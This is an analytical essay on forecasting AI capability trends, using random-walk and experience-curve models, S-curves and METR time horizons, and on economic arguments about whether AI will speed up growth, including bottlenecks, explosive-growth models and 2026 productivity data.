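Cotra's forecast moved by almost twenty years, largely because algorithms had improved faster than she assumed. Any forecast that extends a growth rate can go wrong this way. Researchers have measured how steady such rates usually are by extending trends from a past date, using only the data available then, and comparing the results with what happened next.

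### Moore's law as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested 53 technologies in this way, including transistors, solar panels, milk, beer and many industrial chemicals. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y<sub>t</sub> = y<sub>t−1</sub> + μ + n<sub>t</sub>

Here y<sub>t</sub> is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average change per year, and n<sub>t</sub> is a random shock with a typical size of K. A shock, such as a shortage of raw materials or a lucky invention, affects the cost in that year and every later one. By contrast, someone who fits an ordinary trend line assumes that the technology will return to the line after a bad year. The random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

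The forecast itself is simple. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and add the average past change for each year ahead. For a forecast t years ahead from m years of data, the variance of the error, in units of K<sup>2</sup>, is

t + t<sup>2</sup>/m

The first term comes from the t new shocks that occur before the forecast date. The second comes from not knowing the true slope. The slope estimate is an average over m noisy years, so it has a variance of 1/m, and extending it t years ahead multiplies that variance by t<sup>2</sup>.

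A five-year forecast has a factor of 5 + 25/6, or 9.2, with 6 years of data and 5.5 with 50 years. The typical error is the square root of this factor, 3.0 and 2.3 respectively, so the short record makes the error only about 30% larger. But the forecaster must also estimate K from the same data, which multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This raises the factors to 15.3 and 5.7, making the typical error from the short record about 60% larger than from the long one. The gap widens for more distant dates, and at twenty years the uncorrected factors are 87 and 28.

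These examples roughly match AI performance and Moore's law, since METR's time-horizon series starts in 2019 and the transistor record in 1971. The faster trend in capability indexes that began with reasoning models has only about two years of data. Its factor for a five-year forecast is 17.5, and the correction for small samples is undefined for records of three years or less. Developers release new models every few weeks, but extra data points within the same period hardly improve the forecast, because the estimated slope of a random walk depends only on the first point, the last point and the time between them.

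The size of the yearly shocks usually matters more than the length of the record, as Farmer and Lafond's figures show when put into the formula.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | K | Typical error after 5 years, from 6 years of data | The same, from 50 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 2% | 0.02 | 1.06-fold | 1.05-fold |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
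| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 2.1-fold | 1.8-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 12-fold | 7-fold |

Technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger yearly shocks. In logarithms, the typical shock, K, is about three quarters of the yearly improvement. METR's time horizon has grown faster than any technology in the sample. If its shocks are as large as this pattern suggests, a five-year forecast from six years of data would typically be wrong by a factor of about 20. The doubling time of 196 days implies 640-fold growth in five years, so anything from 30-fold to 13,000-fold would be unsurprising. So far, the time horizon has stayed closer to a straight line on a logarithmic scale than shocks of that size would suggest, so the real uncertainty may be smaller.

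Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, as predicted, but their variance was about twice as large as the simple model implies, because years of unusually fast progress tend to follow one another. Trends occasionally broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. Beyond about 11 years, actual progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast.

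### Wright's law

Farmer and Lafond's model treats progress as something that comes with time. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that it comes with production. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) explains, he was studying how workers who gained experience, and had better tools, could make a fixed design of aeroplane more cheaply. He was not studying new designs. Researchers later applied his rule to technologies in general. If x is the total number of units ever produced, and B and w are constants, Wright's law is

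cost = B × x<sup>−w</sup>

Each doubling of x lowers the cost by the same percentage. Now suppose that total production grows exponentially, so that x = C × e<sup>gt</sup>. Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = B × C<sup>−w</sup> × e<sup>−wgt</sup>

The cost therefore falls exponentially with time, at a rate of w × g, as in Moore's law. As long as production grows at a steady rate, nobody can distinguish the two laws using the price record alone.

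Forecasts based on time and forecasts based on total production differ once production growth changes. Suppose each doubling of total production lowers the cost by 20%, and total production has been doubling every two years. The cost then falls by about 11% a year. If annual output stops growing and stays level, the next doubling of the total takes 2.9 years, the one after that 5.8 and the third 11.5. During that third doubling, the cost falls by only about 2% a year.

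If Wright's view is right and chip costs fall with cumulative production, a slowdown in AI spending would be more serious than it first appears, because chips would also get cheaper more slowly once the industry stopped expanding. The effect might be mild, because AI chips share factories and know-how with phones and other computers, whose production also counts. The industry's research effort had to grow exponentially to keep chip density doubling, which fits Wright's view better than the idea that progress comes with time alone.

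Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws on 62 technologies, using records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law. A law based only on annual production did worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience matters in addition to economies of scale. A law combining Wright's and Moore's fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. The differences between the remaining laws were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law over Moore's, and when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off by a similar amount in the same direction.

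The result was close because production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the database. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of any other pattern to tell the laws apart. Their comparison therefore supports extending a trend while investment keeps growing, but it does not test the case that matters most for AI in the 2030s, when spending can no longer grow several times as fast as the economy.

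### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Many things that start by growing exponentially follow an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The standard version is the logistic curve, whose growth rate is r × (1 − y/L), where y is the current size, L is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the start. The growth rate is still 99% of r when y is at 1% of the ceiling, and falls to half of r when y reaches half the ceiling. Yearly gains start to shrink after this halfway point, which is called the inflection point.

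The table shows an exponential and two S-curves that all start at 1 with nearly the same growth rate. Time is in units of the exponential's doubling time.

| Doubling times elapsed | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 100,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 255 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3,935 | 804 |

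After six doubling times, the lower S-curve is only 6% below the exponential. That difference would be too small to see in METR's data, where errors in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Four doubling times later, the curve is 50% below the exponential. If the doubling time is 131 days, those four doubling times would last less than a year and a half.

Fitting an S-curve to early data does not reliably show where a trend will level off. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), early and middle data left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) warns that such a fit gives false certainty because the choice of curve adds information that is not in the data. If a product's first buyers differ from its potential later buyers, a forecaster cannot estimate the total market from early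 sales, whatever curve they fit.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons in February 2026 and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. They minimised errors in the time horizon itself rather than its logarithm, so a ten-minute error counts the same for a model with a horizon of seconds as for one with a horizon of hours. The few latest models therefore largely determine the curve. After an inflection point, each gain in hours should be smaller than the last, but that same February METR's estimate for the best model rose from about five hours to about twelve.

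Ge and colleagues presented their curve to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not as a firm forecast of their own, and they accepted that the data could not rule out either shape. In their more detailed model, overall ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of S-curves that start one after another can look roughly exponential until the last one levels off. Kurzweil's long run of computing technologies has the same structure. He expected a successor to arrive each time, but Ge and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees another breakthrough.

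Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that exponentials end, but argues that a sceptic has to explain why this one should end soon. Alexander says a sceptic without a model of the causes should use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its usual form, the chance that a trend of age a ends within the next s years is s/(a + s). Alexander's estimate of a 22% chance that AI progress stops following its trend within two years matches the formula's result for a seven-year-old trend (2/9). By the same formula, the faster trend that began in 2024 has about a 50% chance of ending within two years. Alexander doubts what the underlying probability distribution means for AI, and the rule ignores what is known about spending and power, but it is still a useful reminder that the newest and steepest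 trends have the shortest track records.

### Trends that happened to last

Studies of technological progress mostly examine trends that lasted. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. This was reasonable because they wanted to study technologies that improve, but they judged improvement over the whole record. A forecaster near the start of that record could not have known which technologies to leave out.

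Nuclear and solar power followed very different cost trends. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and a solar-powered satellite went into orbit in 1958. By 2013, the price of a solar module had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation, while nuclear electricity had generally become two or three times as expensive. For decades, experts' forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three.

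In 2004, processor clock speed would have looked like one of the safest trends in technology, having doubled every 2.7 years since 1971. Another twenty years at that rate would have brought it to about 670 billion cycles a second, but the fastest desktop chips reached about 6 billion. Assuming typical noise for a technology improving that fast, Farmer and Lafond's formulas would have predicted a three- to fivefold error. The actual error was more than a hundredfold. Clock speed is an extreme case, picked because it failed, but it shows that the formulas can badly underestimate the risk when a physical limit is close.

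A trend can also appear to last because people change what they measure. Nagy and colleagues note that a transistor in a modern chip performs very differently from an early one sold separately, though both count as one unit. In AI the measure changes far more often. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so any longer series has to combine different tests. Nguyen and Fithian date the last point on METR's original time-horizon chart to May 2026. When METR revised its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2019 barely changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days, while the estimate since 2023 fell by a fifth. Short trends are more sensitive to both the choice of tasks and chance.

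### Predictions that Moore's law was about to end

Engineers have expected the end of Moore's law many times. Around 1980, many thought that manufacturers could not use light to print details much smaller than a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre), but manufacturers now use light to print far smaller ones. In 2002 the physicist Laszlo Kish warned that electrical noise might end Moore's law within six to eight years, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. Yet the transistor counts of the largest chips in 2024 were still close to the original trend line, which doubles every two years.

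These predictions failed partly because engineers can focus on working around a known obstacle. Forecasters who see only the obstacle usually expect the end too early, and people who expect a shortage of training text or electricity to end AI progress may be making the same mistake.

But some of the pessimists were right about part of the trend. Clock speeds stopped rising only a few years after Kish's warning, though mainly because of leakage, and transistor density and cost have since improved much more slowly. So whether the predictions failed depends on which quantity "Moore's law" refers to. The repeated false alarms are a good reason to distrust a precise end date, but they don't show that all of a trend's benefits will continue.

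### The record of AI forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that advances the leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

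| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
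| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise very quickly.

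Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%, but the actual score was 72.6%, and forecasters were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Other forecasts were too high. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025 was plausible. By then progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate, without the large jumps he had considered possible. METR's central estimate passed eight hours about six months later.

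Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right to expect no large effect on employment or total output by now. They mainly underestimated AI's performance on tests, its progress in mathematics and the revenue of AI companies. Economists predicting growth therefore have much less reason to raise their forecasts than people predicting the next benchmark score.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 by December. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, half her year-end forecast. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them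 reliably. Within weeks of her original forecast, Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

She also suggested that the time horizon might start to rise faster without a matching rise in ability. A one-hour task is hard to divide among people, but a month-long project usually consists of smaller pieces that several people can work on at once. If AI agents can divide projects in the same way, a model that handles two-week tasks reliably might manage much longer ones with little further improvement.

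### Whether recent errors justify a steeper line

Someone whose forecasts have been too low can correct them by starting from the latest results, by assuming faster future growth, or both. The assumed growth rate greatly affects the forecast. Over three years, METR's doubling time of 196 days since 2019 gives 48-fold growth, while its doubling time of 89 days since 2024 gives about 5,000-fold.

The entries in Todd's list are not independent, so they are weaker evidence for the faster rate than they appear. Better reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and programming at the same time, and probably revenue too, and several misses with the same cause are closer to one surprise than to six. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the field has few forecasts old enough to score. Nearly all of Todd's cover less than two years.

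Farmer and Lafond's model suggests a moderate correction. In the version that best matched their forecast errors, about 63% of one year's surprise carries over into the next year's change, and none into the growth of later years. A forecaster would start from the new, higher level and expect one more unusually fast year, followed by growth at the average rate. The model assumes this average stays fixed, so its forecasts may be too low if reasoning models have permanently raised it. Epoch AI found that a separate, steeper trend line for reasoning models gave the best predictions, but tested it only six months ahead.

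In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had just learned of METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, so the change could have been small or dramatic. Naam, however, uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google to conclude that extrapolations of the time horizon were already far too steep.

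Cotra's January and March forecasts offer a small test of how far to correct a prediction. In November, the best models had a time horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week, on METR's newer tasks, and it was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach about 50 hours by the end of December, twice her January forecast and half the minimum she expected in March. The newer tasks are more open-ended, so the same models might have a longer horizon on the older kind, and the March forecast may prove closer than it looks.

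## From better AI to faster economic growth

Even a correct forecast of AI's time horizon would not be enough to predict economic growth, because technology can improve enormously without growth speeding up. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes a comparison by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. An ordinary desk computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. It has grown at that average rate since 1870, even as electric light, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the internet arrived.

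One explanation for why growth stayed near 2% despite the computer is that no single technology matters much to the growth rate of a large economy. Another is that growth would have slowed without a steady supply of such inventions. Either way, AI might be as important as the computer and still leave growth near 2%, so anyone who expects more from AI has to explain what makes it different.

### What cheaper computing adds to growth

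In growth accounting, economists estimate a technology's contribution to growth by multiplying its share of the economy by its rate of improvement. Suppose people and firms spend 2% of their money on computing, and its price halves every two years, a continuously compounded decline of about 35% a year. Computing then adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

Its contribution ten years later depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage increase in the use of one thing relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%.

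| Elasticity | Spending on computing when its price halves | Share of the economy after ten years | Contribution to growth after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | 0.36% | 0.1 points |
| 1 | Stays the same | 2% | 0.7 points |
| 2 | Doubles | 40% | 14 points |

As a technology gets cheaper, it becomes less important to growth if its elasticity is below 1 and comes to dominate the economy if its elasticity is above 1. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) looked for these effects in 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which lowered overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology's share rose, but Nordhaus found no consistent evidence that its elasticity was above 1.

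### Solow's paradox and the electric motor

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US output per hour had been growing by about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, roughly half its earlier rate. Productivity growth then rose to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, as firms bought more computers and reorganised around them. It averaged only 1.5% again from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

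In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained the delay by comparing computers with electric power. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts.

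The large gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. The new layout usually required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap an old one that still worked. Electric motors did not supply half of factory power until about 1920. David attributed roughly half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity during the 1920s to the change.

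If AI follows the same pattern, we can infer little about its eventual effect from weak productivity growth in its first few years. But electrification also gives reason for caution about expecting a new growth rate, because income per person in the United States stayed close to its 2% path even after factories had reorganised.

### Bottlenecks

Share-times-improvement works for small changes. To study what happens when a technology makes many tasks almost free, economists use a formula for output that depends on how well the tasks can replace each other. With two tasks it is

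Y = (a<sub>1</sub>X<sub>1</sub><sup>−r</sup> + a<sub>2</sub>X<sub>2</sub><sup>−r</sup>)<sup>−1/r</sup>, where r = (1 − σ)/σ

Here Y is total output, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are the amounts of each task, a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> are their weights (which add up to 1), and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the tasks. When σ is below 1, r is positive. In that case, if X<sub>1</sub> becomes infinite, its term falls to zero and output stays finite because X<sub>2</sub> limits it.

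The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an economy that produces essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, the economy may only double in size, because essays can't replace buildings. When the two tasks have equal weights and σ is 0.5, the formula puts output at 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or 1.98 times its old level, and even infinitely fast writing would only raise it to 2 times that level.

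In general, making a share s of the economy free multiplies output by (1/(1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this formula to software, about 2% of the US economy, and to all human cognitive work, which they put at about a third. The table adds two larger cases.

| What becomes free | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
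|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| Cognitive labour (one third) | 1.19× | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| Half of all tasks | 1.35× | 2× | 8× |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6× | 20× | 8,000× |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. At that value, making half of all tasks free raises output by 35%. The results are very sensitive to σ, but the evidence for its value is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate by the economist Alwyn Young that the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.4 to 0.5, while Nordhaus could not distinguish that elasticity from 1.

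The gains in the table are small because it also assumes that nobody changes jobs, for example from programming to nursing or building. Suppose people do all the work at first, AI takes over half the tasks, and the workers it replaces move to the other half and do those tasks as well as the people already doing them. Twice as many people then work on the tasks that limit output, so output rises 2.7-fold instead of 1.35-fold.

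### Weak links in past and future growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought bottlenecks into the theory of AI and growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They treated AI as the latest stage of automation and argued that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, growth can stay steady even as machines take over more tasks every year, because automated tasks become cheaper and so make up less of total spending. Growth explodes only if machines take over every task, including producing new ideas.

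To measure how much automation has mattered, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how far firms had automated each one over time. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would not have happened. Their least favourable value of σ lowers this figure to 57%.

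Jones and Tonetti explain the result by the different speeds at which people and machines improve. A firm gains nothing at the moment it replaces a worker with a machine of equal cost, but the machine then improves at least three percentage points a year faster than the worker would have. This estimate relies heavily on ChatGPT's judgment, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation was half as fast as estimated, the lower bound on the machines' advantage falls almost to zero.

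Their model also shows what explosive growth would require. When capital's share of income is stable, growth in output per person is approximately

h + x/(1 − σ)

where h is the rate at which people get better at their work and x is the rate at which the share of tasks that need people shrinks. That share fell from 67% to 19% between 1950 and 2023, or 1.7% a year. With h at 0.5% a year and σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year would require x to be about 21%, twelve times the historical rate. After ten years at that rate, people would be needed for only about 2.5% of tasks.

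Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If machines improve at the rate they have in American business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. As with Roodman's curve, the infinity means only that the model has stopped being accurate.

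In the slower simulation, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether 3% of tasks can never be automated or all of them eventually can. Economists could therefore learn very little about the long-run outcome from growth data in the coming decades.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI developers to weak links. Some critics accept the bottleneck formula but dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because it predicts earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing some of its risks forward. A hacker who uses AI to break one essential part of the financial system can do great damage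 long before AI has improved all the other parts.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus used "singularity" to mean the point when economic growth passes 20% a year. His model reaches that point if information capital, such as computers and software, can easily replace other inputs. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year, growth accelerates slowly and then goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Wages also rise ever faster, though almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

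He derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Extrapolated date |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Around 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | Negative | – |
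| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive | Over 100 years away |
| Poor measurement is hiding fast productivity growth | Negative | – |

For the last test, Nordhaus reasoned that if official statistics missed improvements in information technology, industries that used it would appear to grow more productive for no visible reason. He found no broad pattern of this kind.

More recent data can update the test of capital's share. In the third quarter of 2026, workers' pay made up 52.7% of the output of American nonfarm businesses, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The other 47.3% went to capital, broadly defined. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches 80%. He had measured an increase in that share of 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that pace it would take another 70 years to reach 80%.

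Nordhaus's tests are better at showing that a singularity has not begun than at predicting when one will. He extended past trends in a straight line, but growth accelerates in his own simulation. He also looked for an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital above 1, whereas growth can explode in Jones and Tonetti's model with an elasticity of 0.3 if machines eventually take over every task. The past data come from firms whose machines could not do their workers' jobs, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when machines can.

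Nordhaus recognised that earlier technologies multiplied human work, whereas the singularity hypothesis is about replacing it. He wrote that a plane that needs one pilot instead of two doubles the pilots' productivity, but a drone that needs none makes it infinite.

### The argument for explosive growth

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, starts from the fact that an economy can build more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. AI that can do any job would remove this limit. Profits would pay for more AI workers, whose output and ideas would help pay for still more. This would restore the feedback that Roodman described, which broke down once richer people began having fewer children.

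The size of the effect depends on what an AI worker costs. Suppose the economy invests 20% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, as Jones and Tonetti assume. If capital produces everything without human help, the yearly growth rate is 20% of the output per dollar of capital, minus 5%. The economy today has about 40 cents of yearly output per dollar of capital, which would mean growth of 3%. But if $30,000 of AI hardware could do work worth $60,000 a year, growth would be 35%. If a fifth of that hardware wore out or became obsolete each year, growth would still be 20%. Full automation leads to explosive growth only if the machines are cheap relative to what they produce, in building and nursing as well as in office work.

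Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted. They were unsure how strictly governments would regulate AI, how much physical bottlenecks would limit production and how quickly automation would proceed.

In Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), investment buys computing power and better algorithms, these increase the share of tasks that AI can do, and the extra output pays for more investment. Like Jones and Tonetti, GATE treats tasks as poor substitutes for one another, so the bottleneck formula alone does not explain why its results are so much more dramatic than theirs. In GATE, effective compute determines how much AI can automate, and effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. Jones and Tonetti base automation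 on records of how American industry changed over several decades. The dispute is mainly about whether effective compute or this historical record is the better guide to AI.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) apply a similar argument to research. They expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. This faster growth hardly matters at first, because AI does so little of the research. But if AI did 1% as much research as people and its work grew tenfold a year, it would match human research after two years and do ten times as much after three.

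They illustrate the pace by imagining the past hundred years squeezed into the decade after 1925. The first moon landing would have come in 1929, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

AI could supply enough research effort to make a century's progress in ten years if its growth continued and its work were as useful as that of human researchers. Research effort that grows by 4% a year rises about 50-fold in a century. If progress depends only on total effort, making the same progress in ten years would require starting at ten times the present level and then increasing effort by nearly 50% a year.

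The larger doubt is whether extra thinking can replace the other parts of research. The Gradient describes a scientist who reads papers and then moves fluids between test tubes. If AI does all the reading, people still have to run the experiment before anyone can write the next paper. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that progress would speed up less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics, than in mathematics and computer science. Their forecast therefore depends on how much technological research can proceed without such experiments, or on how quickly AI-designed robots and simulations could take over the physical work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that the bottleneck formula also applies to research on AI itself.

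### The sceptics' replies

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used growth accounting to estimate AI's effect on productivity over ten years in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from a study suggesting that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the US economy, weighted by its value. Firms could profitably automate 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. He took the average saving to be 27% of labour costs, or about 14% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

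Aghion and the economist Simon Bunel repeated the exercise in 2024 with different inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, around ten times as much. Both are estimates of what AI with roughly the abilities of 2023 could do once firms had adopted it. They leave out new abilities and faster research, which the case for explosive growth depends on.

Acemoglu's figure for the share of work affected already looks low. According to the forecasts that Todd scored, people did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025, more than Acemoglu expected firms to automate in ten years, though using AI's help on a task is not the same as automating it profitably. Even 5.7%, combined with Acemoglu's cost savings, gives a one-time gain of only about 0.8%. For a much larger effect, AI would have to save far more on each task or spread to many more tasks.

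In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve quickly but expect the economy to take decades to make full use of them. Companies have to build products around a new method, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also point out that many people can use AI without using it for much of their work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

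The Gradient gives examples of institutions keeping out existing technology. London Underground train drivers earn close to twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace them at least partly has existed for decades. Much of the economy's slow, heavily regulated work is in housing, energy, transport and health care, which together make up more than a third of US output.

This part of the dispute depends on whether firms must reorganise to benefit from AI. Factory owners could not use electric motors well without new buildings. An AI agent that can read a company's documents, join its meetings and use its existing software might need far less preparation, and new companies could be designed around AI from the beginning. But current models do poorly on much of the work inside AI companies, which are more willing to adopt AI than almost anyone. Either way, construction and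 medicine would still face legal and physical obstacles.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026), compared with an average of 3.1% since 1947 (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). But a single quarter is weak evidence, because growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. The rate was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the last quarter of that year.

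Much of the growth came from building AI systems rather than using them. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports early estimates that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while investment in housing fell by 3.3%. A new data centre counts as output even if its models never make anyone more productive. AI investment also added less to output than the amount spent, because American firms imported many of the chips.

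Output per hour is a better measure of whether AI helps people work. It rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first put the figure at 3.6%, which shows how uncertain early estimates are.

| Growth in US output per hour, non-farm business | Rate per year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, annualised | 4.9% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
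| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Productivity growth has recovered from the slow 2010s, but only to its long-term average, and the recovery began several years before AI was widely used. Output per hour rose by 5.0% over the year in nonfinancial corporations but fell by 0.1% in manufacturing. A technology that affected office work first could produce this pattern, but so could many other causes.

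### Adoption and jobs

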